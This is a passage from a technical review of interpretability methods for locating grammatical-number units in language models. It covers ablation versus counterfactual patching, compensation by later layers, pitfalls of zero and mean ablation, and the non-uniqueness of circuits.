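| De Cao and colleagues, 2021 | output of an LSTM cell | learned | share of verbs flipped | networks with other starting weights |
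| Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2025 | coordinate of a layer's output | zero | accuracy on minimal pairs | random units |
| Kong and colleagues, 2025 | negative input to a hidden MLP neuron | zero | accuracy on minimal pairs | random neurons; neurons that do equal general damage |
| Yao and colleagues, 2026 | hidden MLP neuron | mean and counterfactual | logarithm of the probability ratio | the remaining neurons in the same layers |

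### Necessary, sufficient and contributing units

Suppose a network has two units, A and B, and each has the value 1 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one. The network might choose the plural verb if either unit is 1, or only if both are. It might also add up their contributions, so that the logarithm of the ratio of plural to singular verb probability is −3 + 4A + 2B. All three networks choose the right verb after every subject, but they respond differently to interventions:

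| Rule | Plural subject, A set to 0 | Plural subject, B set to 0 | Singular subject, A set to 1 | Singular subject, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | plural | plural | plural | plural |
| Both units have to be 1 | singular | singular | singular | singular |
| Contributions add up | singular (−1) | plural (+1) | plural (+1) | singular (−1) |

In the first network, setting one unit to 0 has no effect, so an experimenter who ablates units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. In the second, setting either unit to 0 flips the number of every verb, so each looks fully responsible.

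A unit is necessary if the model gets the verb wrong without it, and sufficient if giving it the plural value produces a plural verb after a singular subject. Each unit is sufficient but not necessary in the first network, and necessary but not sufficient in the second. In the third, both units contribute, but measuring only accuracy would attribute the whole effect to A and none to B. Of the six points between −3 and +3 in the log ratio, A accounts for four and B for two.

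Ablation tests whether a unit is necessary. Counterfactual replacement can test necessity or sufficiency, depending on which sentence supplies the value. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend choosing the direction of replacement deliberately, because each direction misses units that the other finds. Many agreement experiments average over both directions, which hides the difference. Solinsky and Pakhomov treated the directions separately and found that the plural features in Pythia-70M behaved more like the second network, and those in Llama-3.1-8B more like the first.

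The toy units are off after a singular subject. If a model marks both numbers, replacing a plural value with a singular one removes a plural signal and adds a singular one. A switch to a singular verb then shows that the changed unit outweighs everything that still marks the subject as plural, which ablation can't show.

Even a sufficient unit may perform only a small part of the computation. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron detects the combination and promotes "Prize". Restoring the neuron's value when the model is run on other words brings "Prize" back, although the model normally needs the head too. Similarly, setting the value of a late-layer neuron that promotes "are" may change the verb's number without showing anything about how the model identified the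 subject.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects these cases to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. A test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause, because the bottle still breaks each time. In a neural network, this can happen when two units drive a third that is already close to its maximum. As a remedy, Mueller proposes switching inactive units on as well as switching active ones off.

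It is unclear how often such exact redundancy occurs. Mueller concedes that no one had demonstrated it in a large language model by 2024. When an output has several causes, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect, at least on the log ratio.

Mueller also warns against joining separately tested causal links into a chain. A boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder does not save the hiker's life. The account of unit 1150 in the English LSTM joins two such links, one from unit 1150 to the number units and one from the number units to the verb. Inferring that unit 1150 affects the verb through the number units would be safe if unit 1150 could set their gates by itself and had no other way to affect the verb.

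### Compensation by later layers

Ablation can also understate a unit's importance when the rest of the model compensates for the damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge. They measured the importance of each layer's attention by how much its output adds directly to the score of the most likely next word, and separately by how far that score falls when they replace the output with one from another prompt.

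For most layers and prompts, the second number was smaller than the first, although it should have been at least as large because ablation also removes information that later layers use. After an ablation, attention in a later layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading word, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together offset about 70% of the loss.

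When later layers partly compensate for an ablation, its effect remains visible but can distort a ranking of components. If a component adds 10 points to the score and later layers restore 70% of the loss, ablating it lowers the score by 3 points. A component that adds 4 points, with no compensation, ranks higher. One control is to hold the later layers at their original values, which isolates the component's direct contribution but ignores any effect that runs through those layers. Another is to ablate the known components first and then repeat the search, which reveals backups such as the attention head in GPT-2 small that Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied.

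McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and tested factual recall, so the 70% doesn't apply to single neurons or to agreement. But later work suggests that many newer models compensate as part of their normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added something in the same direction as what was removed, especially early in the model.

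GPT-2 showed no such pattern. A neuron in Llama could therefore contribute as much to agreement as one in GPT-2 but have a smaller effect when ablated. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a contribution completely puts the model in an unusual state, so its response may come from some other repair mechanism.

### Why zero is a poor stand-in for "absent"

A unit might have a value of 4.8 after singular subjects and 5.2 after plural ones. Setting it to zero removes both the 0.4 difference, which carries grammatical number, and the constant part, which later layers may rely on as a fixed offset. Setting it to its mean removes only the difference.

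*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* gives an example from a different task, in which Qwen3-0.6B had to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 hidden MLP neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for new questions. But replacing the same 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions barely changed the preference. The neurons' typical magnitude was 2.53, and they typically varied by only 0.12 between questions. Zeroing showed that the model needed these neurons, but even with the random control it could not show whether they carried information about a particular capital. The replacement test found no sign that they did.

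A unit that appears to handle agreement could be like this too. This objection is fairly weak for the number units in the English LSTM, because their recorded values depend on the subject's number and removing each one mainly hurts agreement with either singular or plural subjects. The objection is stronger for the units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected, since the main tests set them to zero and none used counterfactual values.

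*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing an activation with its mean, or with its value from another input, removes whatever varies across the chosen sentences and preserves whatever is constant. So if the sentences differ only in the subject's number, the intervention targets number and leaves the rest of the model's grammatical processing largely intact.

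The sentences used to compute the mean can create a false asymmetry. Suppose a unit's activation is −1 after singular subjects and 1 after plural ones, and 80% of the subjects in the sample are singular. The mean is −0.6. Mean ablation then changes the activation by 0.4 in singular sentences and by 1.6 in plural ones, so the unit seems to matter mostly for plurals although it marks singular and plural equally. A singular default in the model would produce the same pattern. Computing the mean over minimal pairs avoids the problem because every subject appears in both singular and plural form.

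Even a balanced mean can be a value that the unit never takes. This unit is always −1 or 1, but its balanced mean would be 0. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constant that harms the model's predictions least, which separates the loss of information from avoidable damage. De Cao and colleagues learn values for the opposite purpose, which is to flip the verb.

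A counterfactual value is one that the unit actually takes after some subject, so it is the best choice for a single unit. But replacing many units can still produce a combination of values that no sentence produces. In an extreme case, intervening on the selected neurons shifted pronouns far more than changing the word itself did. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for a route that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output under an intervention. The dormant pathway objection to changing directions concerns one kind of hidden pathway.

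One check for general disruption is to compare how far the intervention moves the activations with how much they ordinarily vary. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for Gemma 3 and finds the changed activations within the usual range. Activations at a neighbouring word moved about as far, but changing them had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. A similar comparison would help in agreement studies, though it wouldn't settle every case, because an unusual activation can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that earlier work left open how to tell harmless departures from misleading ones, and that in a real network no one knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

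### Units that encode a property without controlling it

A unit can vary reliably with grammatical number and still have little influence on the output. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this in multilingual BERT, where each layer's output has 768 coordinates. They ranked the coordinates by their importance for properties such as number, gender and tense. Two rankings came from probes, and the third used the difference between a coordinate's average values for contrasting groups, such as singular and plural words.

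The coordinates from which a classifier can best read a property are not always those with the largest effect on the model's predictions. One of the probes, which assumed that each coordinate follows a bell curve, was the best at picking small sets of coordinates for a classifier to read. If the model used the same coordinates, changing them should also have had the largest effect. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by shifting the top-ranked coordinates towards their average for another category and counting how often the model predicted the right word in the wrong form, such as "made" for "makes". For Spanish number in the last layer, this happened in 16% of predictions with 140 coordinates from that probe's ranking, and in 40% with 80 coordinates from the ranking by averages.

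Zero ablation would have missed this effect on gender. In most cases, about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 could be set to zero without increasing the error rate. For Spanish gender, zeroing the 50 coordinates ranked highest by averages produced errors in 1% of predictions, and none of these errors was a change of gender. Shifting the same 50 produced errors in 49% of predictions, and in 37% of all predictions the model gave the right word in the wrong gender. The remaining coordinates may carry enough information to make up for the zeroed ones, as in the toy network where either unit is enough.

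However, the experiment shifted the highest-ranked coordinate by eight times the average difference between the categories. The results show that large shifts in these coordinates can control the word's form, but not that the coordinates normally do. The model's input also included the word it had to predict, so the experiment concerns how the model stores a word's own form, not how a verb gets its number from a subject.

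### Number neurons that rarely change the choice

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for single neurons that handle agreement between a determiner and its noun. They started from the claim that a few hidden MLP neurons, called "knowledge neurons", store each fact a model knows. They applied the method for finding these neurons to BERT, using sentences like "Carl cures those horses", where "that horses" would be wrong. The method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value and adds up the gradients of the right word's probability along the way.

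The search found a plural neuron and a singular neuron. The selected neurons included the plural neuron for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural modifiers less probable and most singular ones more probable. The same effects appeared for words not used in the search, such as "both", "several" and "every".

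But the model's choice seldom changed. After Niu and colleagues edited the selected neurons, BERT still preferred the correct determiner in 94.8% of pairs, down from 100%. In three related tests, with irregular nouns, an adjective before the noun, or both, accuracy fell by only 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. They conclude that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

This is good evidence that the neurons aren't necessary for most choices, but weaker evidence of how much they contribute, since the probability ratio can shift a lot without changing the choice. A stronger test of control would switch off the plural neuron while setting the singular neuron to its value from a singular sentence. The search by De Cao and colleagues did something similar in an LSTM and flipped nearly every verb.

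Niu and colleagues also argue that the neurons follow word associations instead of grammar. Suppressing the plural neuron made "scattered" less probable too, although "scattered" usually occurs with plurals but can modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". This counts against the idea that the neuron applies only a grammatical rule. However, the neuron could still signal that the noun is plural, and later parts of the model could use that signal both to choose between "this" and "these", as grammar requires, and to predict words that merely tend to occur with plurals.

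They also edited the weights of GPT-2 XL so that "The authors near the taxi drivers" continued with "is" instead of "are". The change affected other sentences about "the authors" but not sentences about "the pilots". This is weaker evidence about how the model handles agreement, because the editing method ties each change to a particular subject. The method could therefore explain why other subjects were unaffected, even if the model normally uses one general mechanism for all subjects.

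### Syntax, number or word frequency

An effect on agreement is compatible with several roles for a unit, which make different predictions about other sentences:

| What the unit might carry | What else to expect |
|---|---|
| The subject's number, for the verb only | No effect on "this" or "these", or on "it" or "they" |
| The number of a noun, for any purpose | An effect on those words too |
| A preference for common verb forms | A push towards the same form after singular and plural subjects |
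| Something that most predictions need | Similar damage to tasks unrelated to grammar |

Most studies in this literature can't separate the first two roles, because they measure only the verb. Counterfactual replacement helps exclude the third. A unit that always favours "is" has the same value after "boy" and "boys", so exchanging the values has no effect, whereas zero ablation could make the unit look important. Associations between particular words, such as "dogs" and "bark", are harder to exclude because they change with the subject. Sentences with random content words, which Gulordava and colleagues used for behavioural tests, would be a suitable control.

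Random units are a weak control for the fourth role. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) instead compared removing a task's own circuit with removing another task's. They studied five models and six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions but no test of syntax. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on how they scored the components. For circuits made of hidden MLP neurons, the difference was far larger on every task.

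This is encouraging for studies that locate agreement in hidden neurons, but the same neurons did not recur reliably across examples. Those that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. An average over many sentences may therefore miss most of the neurons that matter in any one of them. Agreement sentences are more uniform than arithmetic or science questions, so their neurons might recur more often. Li and Subramani's control could easily be applied to agreement by removing the units for ellipsis and measuring agreement, then doing the reverse.

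Word frequency could also matter if a model had separate mechanisms for rare and common words. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this in five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, mainly on a task that requires copying an earlier word from the text. Circuits found using words from different frequency ranges contained different connections, but connections found with one range also helped with the others. In a smaller test on subject-verb agreement, the connections shared by most ranges recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model.

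A null result like this could mean that the test is too insensitive to find a difference. The experimenters therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules and confirmed that the transformers used different components for each rule. The same method detected that difference. Such positive controls are rare in work on agreement, where they could show, for example, whether comparing neuron lists would reveal two mechanisms in a model that had them.

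### What template sentences leave out

Templates let researchers change one property at a time, but an intervention only shows how the model behaves on sentences like those tested. With their seven sentence patterns, for example, Lakretz and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of the subject from that of the first noun.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) suggests that the problem is common. It compares 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. In one task, the model has to pick the right name, and one variant mentions three people. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. These failures don't contradict the results on word frequency, because changing the words leaves sentence structure alone, whereas these variants can change the structure too.

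Such failures can show which part of an explanation is too narrow, as when the agreement circuit in Pythia-1B did much worse on sentences with an adverb before the verb. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using small variations to find components and a wide range of sentences to confirm an explanation. For agreement, that range should include questions, coordinated subjects, sentences in which another noun comes before the subject, and sentences with no overt cue to where the subject's phrase ends.

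### When several circuits pass the same test

Different explanations of a network can all pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows this with a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two cases where only one input is 1.

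The experimenters ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. On average, each circuit allowed 536 consistent interpretations of what its units compute. Starting from a hypothesis didn't identify a single explanation either, because the two algorithms they tested with counterfactual replacement both matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

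Enlarging the hidden layers from two to five units raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000. That number fell when one network had to compute several functions at once, though the decline levelled off after four functions. A language model uses the same units for many tasks, so it may have fewer alternative explanations than its size suggests. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) nevertheless argues that large language models can be expected to have more than one valid circuit for a task, and proves that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same task.

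Different sets of units can each be enough to change the verb because so many combinations are possible. Suppose four units can add 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the score of the plural verb, and the model switches to that verb when the added points reach 5. The first and last units together are enough, and so are the middle two. The pairs share no units, but neither is a backup for the other, and the model uses all four units in the same way. A larger model has far more subsets of units, so many of them will add nearly the same total.

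*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found something similar when it tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The questions required two steps, such as finding the country of the Eiffel Tower and then its capital. Setting the neurons to their values from the first step usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("France") to the final one ("Paris"). Among the questions where the whole group had this effect, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce it in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This was more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer, as expected if the neurons' contributions add up and the preference flips once their total passes a threshold.

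Some apparent conflicts between circuits disappear when the experimenter reports each unit's contribution instead of a single set of units that flips the model's choice of verb form. Different scoring methods can also select different neurons. Li and Subramani used two common methods on the same models and tasks, and only 16% of the neurons selected by either method were selected by both. Readers should therefore check that two studies scored neurons in the same way before concluding that their models handle agreement differently.

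Reporting contributions doesn't help when explanations disagree about what the units compute. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that the disagreement may not matter if the aim is to predict or control the output, since any explanation that makes this possible is good enough. It does matter for a claim about which units handle syntax. The best response is then to add tests for which the explanations predict different results, such as removing the number information to test whether a model marks both singular and plural or only plural.

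An explanation should also account for the units it leaves out, so Yao and colleagues changed the neurons outside their circuit as well. A circuit from the XOR network would often fail this test, because the network has many working circuits and each leaves out units that others use.
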